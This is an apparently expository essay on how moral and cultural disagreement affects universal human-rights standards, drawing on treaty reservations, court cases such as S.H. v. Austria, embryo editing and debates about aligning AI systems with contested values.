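A state that joins a treaty may enter a reservation, a statement that it does not accept part of the treaty. Reservations therefore measure disagreement more directly than votes do. The women's convention, adopted in 1979, is a demanding example because it affects marriage, inheritance and religion. The following figures come from counting the texts in the United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*, which lists every reservation and declaration still in force.

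| Position | Parties (out of 189) |
|---|---|
| No reservation or declaration | 128 |
| Only on Article 29, which sends disputes between states to arbitration or the International Court of Justice | 16 |
| On other matters | 45 |

Of the 45 states in the last row, 25 name Article 16, which requires equality in marriage and the family, and 15 cite Islam or Islamic law. Islam accounts for only part of the disagreement over the family, since 13 of the 25 do not mention it. India declares that it will not interfere in the personal affairs of any community without that community's initiative and consent. Israel excludes the family laws of its religious communities where they conflict with the article. The United Kingdom has only a minor reservation to the article, concerning adoption, but it also exempts the throne, the peerage and the affairs of religious denominations from the convention.

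Broad reservations are more damaging than numerous ones. Saudi Arabia accepts no obligation to observe terms that contradict the norms of Islamic law, so nobody can tell from its reservation which terms it has accepted. Austria objected that a similarly general reservation by Pakistan raised doubts about Pakistan's commitment. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Reservations* explains that the convention bars reservations incompatible with its object and purpose, and that states are supposed to treat reservations as temporary. Some have done so, including Mauritania, which in 2014 narrowed its reservation from the whole convention to two articles.

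The Saudi government app Absher illustrates the problem. Until 2019 it let a man grant or cancel permission for a woman under his guardianship to travel abroad, and it could alert him when she used her passport. Article 15 of the convention gives women and men the same rights to freedom of movement, so the app seems plainly to fail the human-rights test. The Saudi government could cite its reservation, and a critic could reply that such a sweeping reservation is void. Knowing that the convention has 189 parties would not settle their dispute over what Saudi Arabia agreed to.

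The reservation did not represent the views of all Saudis either. In 2016 more than 14,000 people signed a petition by Saudi women against male guardianship, and in 2019 the government let women over 21 travel without a guardian's permission.

### The doubts in their own texts

Cultural objections to universal rights are older than the Universal Declaration. While the UN commission was still drafting it, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) asked how it could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. The argument rests on three propositions:

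- People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences.
- Nobody has found a scientific technique for ranking cultures by quality.
- Values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's beliefs is less applicable to mankind as a whole.

Even if science cannot rank cultures, as the second proposition holds, it doesn't follow that everyone ought to respect them all, and that duty is itself a universal moral claim. The anthropologists' statement also offers little to people oppressed by their own community, beyond the hope that "underlying cultural values" will restrain a bad government. Its historical complaint is much stronger. Colonial powers had used claims about universal values to justify ruling other peoples, which is a good reason to ask who is applying the test and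 to whom.

The anthropologists later reversed their position. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, and that the members voted in 1999 for a declaration defending human rights. The 2020 statement calls rights inherent in human existence, but says no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of them on another.

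Muslim governments in the Organization of the Islamic Conference drew up a rival list of rights, *The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam* (1990). It guarantees everyone the right to life but allows killing for a reason prescribed by sharia, or Islamic law. The list resembles the Universal Declaration in many places but ranks sharia above every right it contains.

The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation revised its human rights declaration in November 2020 to align it with universal human rights, according to SUHAKAM, Malaysia's human rights commission. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Islamic Documents on Human Rights* notes that the new version does not specifically invoke sharia, but still finds it lacking on family values, freedom of speech and political participation. Brookings' *The Organization of Islamic Cooperation's Declaration on Human Rights* regards the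 document as mostly symbolic, since neither version is binding. Several member states still make the women's convention subject to sharia, so the new wording does not necessarily mean that they have stopped ranking sharia above human rights conventions.

Asian governments made a milder objection in the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, which they wrote to prepare for a UN conference in Vienna. They accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". They also opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. Asian campaign groups meeting in the same city replied with their own declaration, in which they rejected cultural practices that violate universally accepted rights, including women's rights.

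The Vienna conference agreed that states must bear regional particularities in mind, but that they have a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. Every side could accept this wording because it leaves open what to do when the particularities and the rights conflict.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, gave the classic defence of universal rights in his introduction to a UNESCO volume. He described a meeting of a UNESCO national commission where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Writers often attribute this remark to the drafters of the Declaration instead.

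Maritain was less optimistic about applying the list. He thought liberals and communists might write almost identical lists and still disagree about which value should limit the others.

The American philosopher John Rawls called agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus. Each side accepts the shared principles as right for its own religious or philosophical reasons. This makes the agreement more stable than a truce, which either side might break if it became stronger.

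Rawls's short list of human rights for all peoples included life, freedom from slavery, personal property, some freedom of conscience, and similar treatment of similar cases, but no general right to free expression or to vote. A test based on that list would rule out using software to organise forced labour, but probably not a state making chatbots refuse to discuss a massacre.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor hoped for an "unforced consensus" in which nobody has to adopt someone else's outlook. He separated a norm from its justification and from the legal form that protects it. His main example was reformist Buddhism in Thailand, whose followers could support democracy and human rights because of their commitment to non-violence and to each person's own search for enlightenment. They did not need the Western idea of a right as something an individual owns. The same commitment might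 make them stricter than the conventions about some uses of technology, such as experiments on animals, so groups that share norms can still set different limits.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar, argues from within Islamic tradition that sharia is a human interpretation of sacred texts, made in particular historical circumstances. Following his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, he proposes basing modern law on the Koran's earlier verses, revealed in Mecca, which he reads as addressing all people as equals. He thinks the later verses, revealed in Medina, answered the needs of a particular community.

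An-Na'im also tested his method on a hard case, the amputation of a thief's hand. Almost everyone agrees that cruel punishment is wrong, but a believer who thinks God prescribed this penalty will not call it cruel. An-Na'im concluded that reinterpretation could severely restrict the punishment in practice but would probably not abolish it in principle. Reform from within can widen agreement and still leave some disagreement, even about an absolute right like freedom from cruel punishment.

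The American political scientist Jack Donnelly accepts that most societies in history, including Western ones, had no concept of human rights. He defends a "relative universality", the view that people everywhere now need these rights because modern states and markets expose them to similar threats. Donnelly expects agreement on broad concepts, such as a right to political participation, but allows societies some choice in how to interpret them and more in how to put them into practice. Many disputes about technology concern these choices. For example, two countries may both protect privacy and reasonably differ on how long a phone company should keep its records.

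### Human rights as a common standard for AI

The developer of an AI model used in many countries has to choose whose values it follows. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into AI would impose it on them. Adopting each society's own principles is not enough, because some popular practices are oppressive and the design of a global technology affects people in many societies. Gabriel therefore looks for a global overlapping consensus and considers human rights a promising candidate, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

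Gabriel notes that negative rights have wide support but only rule things out, so they do not determine which goals an AI system should pursue. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would supply goals but have much less support. Gabriel also examines ethical codes written for AI. A survey of 84 of them found that the same five principles recurred, including fairness and privacy, but that the codes differed widely on what the principles meant. Few contributions came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

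In a 2026 essay, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues that human rights are no "escape hatch" from philosophy, because anyone who applies them must already have some idea of what a person is, what counts as harm and when consent is meaningful. Philosophers have studied these questions thoroughly and still disagree, which Risse calls a structural stalemate. Targeted political manipulation, for instance, may be wrong because it violates people's dignity, or only because it harms society. A regulator who holds the second view has no objection to manipulation that doesn't harm society.

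The reservations include an example of Risse's point about persons. Malta and Monaco do not accept that the article on marriage and the family obliges them to legalise abortion. Someone who believes an embryo is a person will regard discarding one after a genetic test as killing, while someone who does not will regard it as a medical decision. Both can endorse the right to life, and the treaty's wording does not settle which of them is right.

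Risse's objection does not defeat Gabriel's proposal in the clearest cases, because nobody needs a theory of personhood to know that a prisoner is a person. The objection is much stronger where the reasons for a right determine whom it protects. Risse would still apply rights as firm limits where the stakes are grave and irreversible, as with lethal force or loss of liberty. He would also have governments regularly review their working definitions, so that definitions adopted for convenience do not come to be treated as true.

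*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) argues that most work on AI and human rights treats two rights as side issues: the right to take part in and pass on one's culture, and the right to development, which entitles peoples and individuals to share in economic, social, cultural and political progress. Cultural rights are well established in the Universal Declaration and the economic and social covenant. The right to development has strong support in poorer countries and is included in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but some Western states are reluctant to accept it as binding. When the General Assembly adopted a declaration on it in 1986, the United States cast the only vote against.

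In this dispute, Western governments resist a right that most other governments endorse, so an assessor who used only the rights that Western states emphasise would be taking sides. Including the right to development does not make the test neutral, because governments have pursued development through forced assimilation and the displacement of minorities, as Kriebitz and colleagues acknowledge. If a government trained a translation system on a minority's recorded songs to offer schooling in their language, some elders might object because the songs are sacred. The government could cite the right to development and the elders could cite cultural rights, and no treaty ranks one above the other.

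### What a user of the test can rely on

| Agreement on | How far it exists | Consequence for judging a technology |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Widely, apart from reservations | A government can seldom deny that privacy or free expression matters |
| Core cases | Mostly, with disputed edges | Nearly all would condemn testing a brain implant on unwilling prisoners |
| Ranking | Hardly at all beyond absolute rights | States can agree that police cameras affect privacy and differ on whether safety justifies them |
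| Reasons | No | This matters little in core cases and a great deal for embryos or the dead |

The best evidence of agreement on core cases is how governments respond to accusations. A state accused of torture almost always denies it or calls the treatment something else, and hardly any government defends torture as such. The International Court of Justice reasoned in a 1986 case about the use of force that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct by appealing to an exception. Even if such states are only trying to avoid trouble, they are recognising a public standard that critics can hold them to, which is most of what the human-rights test needs.

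The steps of the human-rights test that come before balancing depend least on a shared ranking, but one of them, legality, still favours societies that govern by written statute. The Human Rights Committee does not accept traditional, religious or customary law as a basis for restricting expression. This choice between ways of governing may be right, since people can check and challenge a published law more easily.

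Judging proportionality requires ranking competing interests, and the treaties mostly don't provide a ranking. The European Court of Human Rights partly allows for this by giving states latitude on moral questions. A person who scores the loss of privacy as moderate and the gain in safety as serious is therefore using a particular society's ranking, or their own. They can still defend it with reasons, but they should not present it as something 175 states have signed.

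## Finding out what kind of disagreement it is

Two people who rank privacy and safety differently may never agree about a police camera. But people often assume too early that a dispute is about ranking, when they actually disagree about whether the camera works or what the police do with the pictures. Five questions help to locate the disagreement before anyone declares it unsolvable:

1. Do the two sides believe different facts?
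2. Do they describe the use differently?
3. Do they give the same interests different weights?
4. Do they disagree about who counts, meaning whose rights and interests matter at all?
5. Does one side see a wrong where the other sees none?

One way to find out whether a disagreement is factual or moral is to ask whether one side would change its verdict if it conceded the disputed fact. If a proper trial showed that the Met's cameras find dangerous people whom officers alone would miss, a critic who thought the cameras wasted police time should now accept them, but a critic who objects that scanning treats every passer-by as a suspect would have no reason to change their mind. People sometimes give a factual reason for a moral objection, perhaps because evidence sounds more respectable, so it is best to ask critics before the trial which result would change their minds.

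| Disagreement about | Test that helps most | What could move the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Human-rights test, at the necessity step | A trial or published figures |
| Description | Universal-law test, at the maxim | Finding the detail that each side cares about |
| Weight | Human-rights test, at the proportionality step | Safeguards that make the interference lighter |
| Who counts | Neither | Arguments about personhood, or a method that avoids the disputed being |
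| Whether there is a wrong | Human-rights test for what a state may forbid, Kant for what people owe each other | Identifying a victim |

The human-rights test suits factual disputes because the state bears the burden of proof. In disputes about description, one can test critics with the same check that exposes a rigged maxim, which is to change a detail of the use and ask whether they would still object. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) illustrates how much wording can matter with a 2020 Pew Research Center survey. Majorities in all 20 countries surveyed favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 16 of those countries, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, although the treatment could not be developed without it.

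A dispute about weight may shrink even if nobody's values change. If the police delete data sooner or scan fewer streets, a person who rated the intrusion as serious may now rate it as moderate. Disputes about who counts are harder to resolve, but a new technique can sometimes avoid them. Since 2007 scientists have been able to turn adult skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, so a person who opposes destroying embryos can support much of the same medical research.

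The questions partly depend on each other. If embryos are persons, it hardly matters how many couples would benefit from experiments that destroy them. The facts are usually the easiest to settle, so it makes sense to start with them, but also to check early whether a disagreement about who counts morally would make them irrelevant.

### What people share when they disagree about AI

A survey can show which kind of disagreement is common. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI. Each person saw 12 uses, drawn at random from either 50 personal or 50 organisational ones. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities they thought it had (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

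Average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. The five qualities explained 91.4 per cent of the variation in these averages when the researchers predicted each use from the other 99. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 per cent, so weighing harms against gains leaves out part of what people object to. For the 40 organisational uses that did not concern how people treat AI itself, the fitted equation is:

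Rating = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

R, B, D, U and A are the shares of participants who ticked risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. For nuclear weapons the shares were 0.94, 0.08, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.64. The equation then gives about 1.3, almost exactly the actual rating. This is not an independent check, since the researchers used the same rating to fit the equation.

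Unnaturalness strongly affects the ratings. Participants gave a romantic relationship with an AI robot 1.89 on average, and 97 per cent of those asked about it ticked "unnatural". In the equation for personal uses, that quality lowers the predicted rating by about 1.5 points. Without it the rating would be about 3.4, not far below the neutral 4. Neither the human-rights test nor, on most readings, Kant's treats unnaturalness as a wrong in itself, so people who object on this ground may think the tests are at fault.

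Supporters and opponents of a use often perceived it similarly. Across the 100 uses, the correlation between the two groups' answers was 0.69 for risk, 0.66 for reduced accountability, 0.59 for dishonesty and 0.55 for unnaturalness, but only 0.20 for benefit. Both sides may agree that a use is risky but disagree about whether anybody gains from it. Whether anybody gains is partly a question of fact, and a company that claims a benefit could provide evidence for it.

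However, a tick shows that a person sees some risk, not how much, and people may tick whatever fits a verdict they have already reached. When Eriksson and colleagues averaged the two groups' perceptions to remove this effect, the qualities explained 46.6 per cent of the variation. The 91.4 per cent figure also describes average ratings. Only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance. Two people can therefore disagree sharply about a use whose average rating is easy to predict. The survey covered only the United States, and a high rating shows that Americans accept a use, not that it is right.

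### Handyside and the margin of appreciation

Courts also have to decide how to handle moral disagreement. The European Court of Human Rights relies on the margin of appreciation, which it first developed for emergencies and extended to morals in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws, although the book had appeared in several other European countries.

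The European Court found no violation. It saw no uniform conception of morals in the laws of European states, and it thought national authorities were better placed than international judges to say what morals required in their country. It kept the final decision for itself, holding that the national margin of appreciation goes "hand in hand with a European supervision". It also held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

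The Court widens the margin on sensitive moral questions where European states have no consensus, but narrows it when an important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. These two considerations conflict in decisions about having children, which are both intimate and morally sensitive.

### Donated eggs and sperm in Austria

Two married couples in Austria needed in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with a donor. In the first couple, both partners were infertile, and they needed donated sperm. In the second, the wife produced no eggs. A 1992 law banned egg donation altogether. It also banned sperm donation for IVF, but allowed a doctor to place donated sperm directly in the womb.

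The couples first won in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2010), where a chamber of seven judges found that Austria had discriminated against them. The judges reasoned that because Austria allowed both IVF and sperm donation, it needed particularly persuasive reasons to forbid combining them. Austria appealed to the Court's 17-judge Grand Chamber, which held in November 2011, by 13 votes to 4, that there was no violation.

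The Grand Chamber accepted that the ban interfered with the couples' private and family life. Neither side disputed that it had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, so the judges considered only whether it was necessary. They found a "clear trend" towards allowing donation, though by 2011 eight states, including Austria, still banned egg donation and four banned sperm donation. The judges called the trend an emerging European consensus, but said it did not rest on "settled and long-standing principles" and so did not decisively narrow the margin.

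The judges also held that moral concerns and social acceptability are not enough in themselves to justify a complete ban on a technique. Austria had other reasons, including the risk that clinics would exploit poorer women as donors and the wish to avoid splitting motherhood between a genetic mother and the woman who gives birth. The judges admitted that Austria could have handled these problems with a law that allowed donation. On a strict reading of the necessity step, that admission should have decided the case against Austria. Because Austria had a wide margin of discretion, the judges asked instead whether it had exceeded that margin.

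Four judges dissented, and their objections are strong. The Grand Chamber assessed the ban as of 1999, when Austria's constitutional court had upheld it, but ruled 12 years later. Even in 1998, a survey showed that only 8 of 39 states expressly prohibited egg donation and 5 prohibited sperm donation. The dissenters thought the majority had set an unusually low threshold for giving states latitude despite an existing consensus. Judge de Gaetano, who voted with the majority, thought the number of states on each side was irrelevant. He wanted the Court to ask whether the technique respects human dignity, and recalled that a European consensus had led to gross injustice in the past.

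Much of the dispute was about facts. Doctors can study the medical risks to egg donors, and psychologists can study children who grow up with a genetic and a birth mother, since other European countries had allowed donation for years. Part of it was about how to describe the families, because Austria saw split motherhood where the couples saw a family much like an adoptive one. The rest was about how much weight to give public unease. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2011) complains that the judgment relied on unease among sections of society without establishing who these people were or how many there were. It adds that appeals to moral sensitivity often hide a wish to preserve a discriminatory hierarchy. Working through the five questions would at least have shown how much of the unease remained once the factual worries had been answered.

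### Whether the margin gives up universality

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that the margin of appreciation accepts moral relativism in principle, and so conflicts with the idea that human rights are universal. In S.H., a couple's protection depended on which side of a border they lived on. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a former judge of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, objected that the doctrine presupposes truly democratic states with independent courts, and that it grew up in a fairly homogeneous Western Europe. Since nobody can now assume these conditions in every member state, he wanted Europe to reconsider the doctrine.

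The best defence uses the legal philosopher George Letsas's distinction between two meanings of the margin. The first concerns how far a right extends against the public interest, and the second concerns how closely an international court should review a national decision. A court that defers in the second sense can hold that there is a right answer and that a national parliament is more likely to find it. The Grand Chamber expressed itself this way in S.H., where it refused to consider whether another law would have struck a fairer balance.

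The margin also has limits. The Court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on private sex between men in Dudgeon's case, although many people there supported the ban on moral grounds. Even when the Court defers to a state, it can still put pressure on that state. The Grand Chamber told Austria to keep its rules under review, and in 2015 Austria legalised egg donation and sperm donation for IVF.

This defence is only as good as the national decision it relies on. The Grand Chamber observed that Austria's parliament had not thoroughly reassessed its rules in light of newer science and attitudes, which weakens the claim that parliament was better placed to judge. The judges also counted it in Austria's favour that couples could legally go abroad for treatment. Jackson (2012), in *S.H. and Others v. Austria*, points out a tension between the margin and access to treatment across borders. If the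 technique wrongs someone, it wrongs them in Spain too, and a ban that leaves couples free to travel mainly stops those who cannot afford the journey.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes causes a sharper dispute about reproduction, because the child would pass the changes on to any descendants. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of descendants. Under the article, as under Kant's test of maxims, whether an act is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. The article forbids editing an embryo to rid a child and its descendants of a fatal disease, but it does not forbid a treatment for an adult that accidentally alters the patient's sperm.

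The treaty bound 29 countries in 2022, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* records that the Council's experts re-examined the article that year and found no grounds for amending it. They clarified that nobody may use edited embryos for procreation and that the article covers research as well as treatment, though scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory to learn about disease.

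Countries outside the treaty have similar rules. The Guardian (2026) counts 70 countries with laws against heritable editing and none that allows it. In July 2026 Japan's parliament banned implanting edited embryos, with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. China amended its criminal code after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had produced gene-edited twins, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. In the United States, Congress adds a clause to its spending bills every year to stop the drug regulator from considering trials of heritable editing.

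Companies are nevertheless preparing for the ban to end. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that two start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have already closed, but Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics in March 2026. Origin aims to prove that the benefits of its technique outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). Undark reports that another company, Preventive, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

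The companies treat safety as the main question, and that question is still open. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes how a Columbia University team edited embryos that it did not intend to implant. The team used base editing, a method that rewrites single letters of DNA. Some embryos became mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells (The New York Times, 2026). A fertility doctor outside the team called the method promising, but the bioethicist Ana Iltis warned that some harmful effects might appear only after birth. A clinic can't rule out mosaics by testing, because it can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo.

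Countries also differ in how many couples need embryo editing. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening IVF embryos, a milder measure than editing them. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. In India, up to 200 couples may be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and in sub-Saharan Africa thousands may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Regulators in Washington and Lagos could therefore apply the same necessity test and reach different answers without disagreeing about values.

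People also describe embryo editing differently. The companies call it preventing disease. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, objected in 2018 that an embryo before implantation "is not an actual person but a possible person". Nobody is yet ill, and the parents can choose not to have this child. On that view, editing resembles an infertility treatment for people who want a healthy child of their own. One biotech founder, Max Berry, told a conference that the technique is only useful for enhancement, such as making babies taller or cleverer.

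The universal-law test helps separate these descriptions. Parents who edit an embryo to give their child an advantage in height act on a maxim that fails, since nobody would gain an advantage if every parent did it. Parents who remove the gene for a fatal disease act on a maxim that passes. A parent who edits for intelligence because they value it for its own sake would also pass, so the test does not condemn all enhancement.

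### The embryo as an input

Neither test can determine whether an embryo counts as a person. The user has to decide that first, and the verdicts follow from that decision.

| Use and test | If an embryo counts as a person | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying embryos in editing experiments: human-rights test | Violates the right to life | Violates nobody's right to life, though a state may regulate it |
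| Destroying embryos in editing experiments: humanity test | Uses the embryos merely as means | Uses nobody, if the donors agreed |
| Implanting an embryo after a safe edit for a fatal disease: human-rights test | Resembles treating a sick child with the parents' consent | Parents can claim respect for private life, so a state must justify a ban |
| Implanting an embryo after a safe edit for a fatal disease: humanity test | The patient could rationally agree | The future child could rationally agree |

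If embryos count as persons, the experiments are much worse, but that gives little reason to object to a safe cure. An opponent who also rejects the cure must have another reason.

Courts have given different answers about when the right to life begins. In *Vo v. France* (2004), the European Court left the question to each state. The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among states in the Americas, protects life by law "in general, from the moment of conception". Costa Rica relied on this when it banned IVF, which usually involves losing some embryos. In 2012 the Inter-American Court decided the question itself, reading "conception" as the moment when an embryo implants in the womb. It held that the ban violated the rights of infertile couples.

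Some opponents of heritable editing worry less about embryos than about the generations that follow. The bioethicists Sykora and Caplan (2017) argued in *The Council of Europe should not reaffirm the ban on germline genome editing* that the ban would block research into new treatments for inherited disease. In November 2026 they added that scientists may be able to make edits reversible, which they think undermines the case for the ban, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026).

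Their proposal would work well as a test of why people disagree. A reliable way to reverse gene edits should reassure opponents who fear that a mistake will spread through the population and become impossible to remove. It should not reassure opponents who think nobody may choose another person's genes, because the edited person still has to live with the choice until somebody reverses it. Supporters can test their own position by asking whether they would accept a ban if edits proved permanently unsafe.

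### Images that offend believers

Suppose a man asks an image generator for cartoons mocking the founder of a religion, and posts them online. Believers are deeply hurt, and some want the state to punish him. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict expression to protect public morals, and Article 20 requires them to prohibit incitement to religious hatred.

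The Human Rights Committee has settled more of this than many governments admit. Its general comment on expression bars states from basing public morals on a single tradition. It also holds that laws against showing a lack of respect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, are incompatible with the covenant, except for incitement under Article 20. A law may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers, and may not punish criticism of religious leaders. So a state that has joined the covenant may not jail the man merely because his cartoons insult a faith. The rule against single traditions would not be enough to protect him, because several religions could jointly support a law against mocking anyone's sacred figures.

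Whether a picture amounts to incitement is largely a question of fact. The Rabat Plan of Action, which UN experts adopted in 2012, lists six things to consider: the social and political context, the speaker's position, the intent, the content and form, how widely the material spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. By these criteria, the cartoons would probably not count as incitement, but a fake photograph of a minority desecrating the majority's temple, posted during a riot, probably would, even though it mocks nobody's beliefs.

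The European Court has taken a different view from the Committee. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), it accepted that Austria could seize a film that ridiculed Christian beliefs, to protect people's right "not to be insulted in their religious feelings". It relied on the margin of appreciation, which the Committee rejects for expression. A ban on the same cartoons could therefore be lawful under one treaty and unlawful under the other. The Committee's reading also does not bind states. Pakistan joined the covenant in 2010 and still has the death penalty for insulting Muhammad.

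Denmark's dispute over Koran burnings shows how a disagreement about facts can become one about fairness. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, but in 2023, after public burnings of the Koran had led to threats, it made improper treatment of important religious texts a crime. The government's main argument was security, a factual claim that evidence could confirm or refute. The new law protects every recognised religion, but a critic can still object that it rewards people who threaten violence, and that a more peaceful community whose feelings were equally hurt would have received no protection.

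Kant's tests offer some support for the believers' objection, but not for a ban. The man's maxim passes the universal-law test, since ridicule would still work if everyone did it. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, however, Kant lists mockery among the vices that violate the respect people owe one another. By that standard, cartoons that hold believers up to contempt are wrong, but cartoons that attack a doctrine are not necessarily wrong. Kant also defended public criticism of religion, and he did not think the state should enforce duties of virtue.

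Both the Committee and Kant thus depend on separating an insult to a belief from an insult to a person. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued in 2009 that this misses what hurt many Muslims about the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad. In her account, they had a close, living relationship with the Prophet and modelled themselves on him, so the cartoons injured something in them. A secular reader may accept this account and still think the law should not protect the relationship, because any group could claim the same kind of injury. But that reader then has to defend the line between belief and person rather than treat it as obvious.

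The covenant also lets the developer choose whether its generator will draw the cartoons. A company that refused to mock one religion's founder but readily mocked another's would be hard to defend under any of the tests. Refusing all such pictures and allowing them all are both consistent rules, though, and no further fact about the cartoons would persuade someone who thinks making them is wrong in itself. The believers and the cartoonist could still discuss who should write the generator's rule and how much say each of them should have.

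## Deciding by a fair procedure instead

If the believers and the cartoonist stop arguing about the cartoons and start discussing who should write the image generator's rule, they have moved from a substantive test to a procedural one. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people who argue in good faith will go on disagreeing about some uses of technology.
2. They still need one decision that applies to everybody.
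3. No side may impose its view merely because it is sure of being right.
4. Therefore, whether the decision is acceptable depends on how people reach it.

Rawls argues in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that disagreement persists because of what he calls the burdens of judgement, the reasons why careful and honest people reach different conclusions. The evidence is complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter give them different weights, and vague concepts leave room for borderline cases. People also judge by their whole experience of life, which differs from one person to the next. Rawls calls this disagreement reasonable because it does not come from stupidity or selfishness. A tobacco company that disputes the harm of smoking to protect its sales is not disagreeing reasonably in this sense.

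In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people want a common decision although they disagree about what to do. Live facial recognition fits this description because a street either has the cameras or does not, so shoppers there cannot each choose whether to be scanned. A sexual AI companion fits it much less well, since each adult can decide whether to subscribe. Before anyone designs a procedure, it is therefore worth asking whether people could each decide for themselves.

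Waldron opposes imposing a view out of respect for people, because counting each person's vote equally treats everyone as capable of thinking about justice. He adds that referring a dispute to a court does not avoid voting, because judges also settle disagreements by majority, as the European Court did over Austria's ban on egg donation. He therefore objects to letting courts strike down laws for violating rights, at least in countries where elections work reasonably well and most people take rights seriously.

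A resident who loses a fair vote on the cameras has a reason to put up with them, but no reason to change her mind about whether they are wrong. The argument also does not support voting on torture, because disagreement about torture is not reasonable.

### Kant's test as a real discussion

Habermas starts from Kant and reaches a similar conclusion. A person applies Kant's universal-law test alone, by asking whether everyone could act on a maxim. Under Habermas's discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. The person proposing a maxim therefore has to put it to the others and hear what they say.

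Habermas took his rules for such a discussion largely from Alexy, who also devised the balancing formula. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any claim, introduce a new one, and express their wishes and needs. Nobody may use pressure to stop them.

This helps with the weakest step of Kant's test, the choice of description. The seller with the cloned voice can tell himself that he is "phoning a potential customer", but in a discussion the father can reply that the caller pretended to be his daughter. The seller then has to defend his description or give it up. Discussion can also bring out interests that even a conscientious person would miss when thinking alone. A police officer who has never been wrongly stopped may not think of what it is like for a teenager to have to prove his identity in front of his friends.

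The principle still contains the word "could", so the people affected need not all actually agree. Full agreement on a contested law is very unlikely, and Habermas accepts majority decisions as provisional, as long as they follow a discussion that the minority remains free to reopen.

### Why training an AI model does not settle the matter

A company that trains a chatbot has to choose how it answers contested questions, even though its users disagree about them. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that everyone such a system may affect should have good reason to accept its answers. The reason could be epistemic, showing that an answer is probably right, or political, showing that it was reached in a legitimate way, so that even people who think it wrong could accept it.

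Schuster and Kilov examine three methods of giving a model values. Crowdsourcing collects moral judgements from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, the model learns to follow a written list of principles. Schuster and Kilov conclude that none of these methods supplies either kind of reason on morally controversial questions, and that accommodating reasonable disagreement remains an open problem.

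Suppose a user asks whether a clinic may discard an embryo after a genetic test, and the model answers yes because 70 per cent of the raters preferred that answer. Their preference is weak evidence that the answer is right, since they may share a mistake. It also gives a Catholic user no political reason to accept the answer, because she had no part in choosing the raters. A written principle such as "avoid harm" would not settle the dispute either, because the dispute is about whether anyone is harmed.

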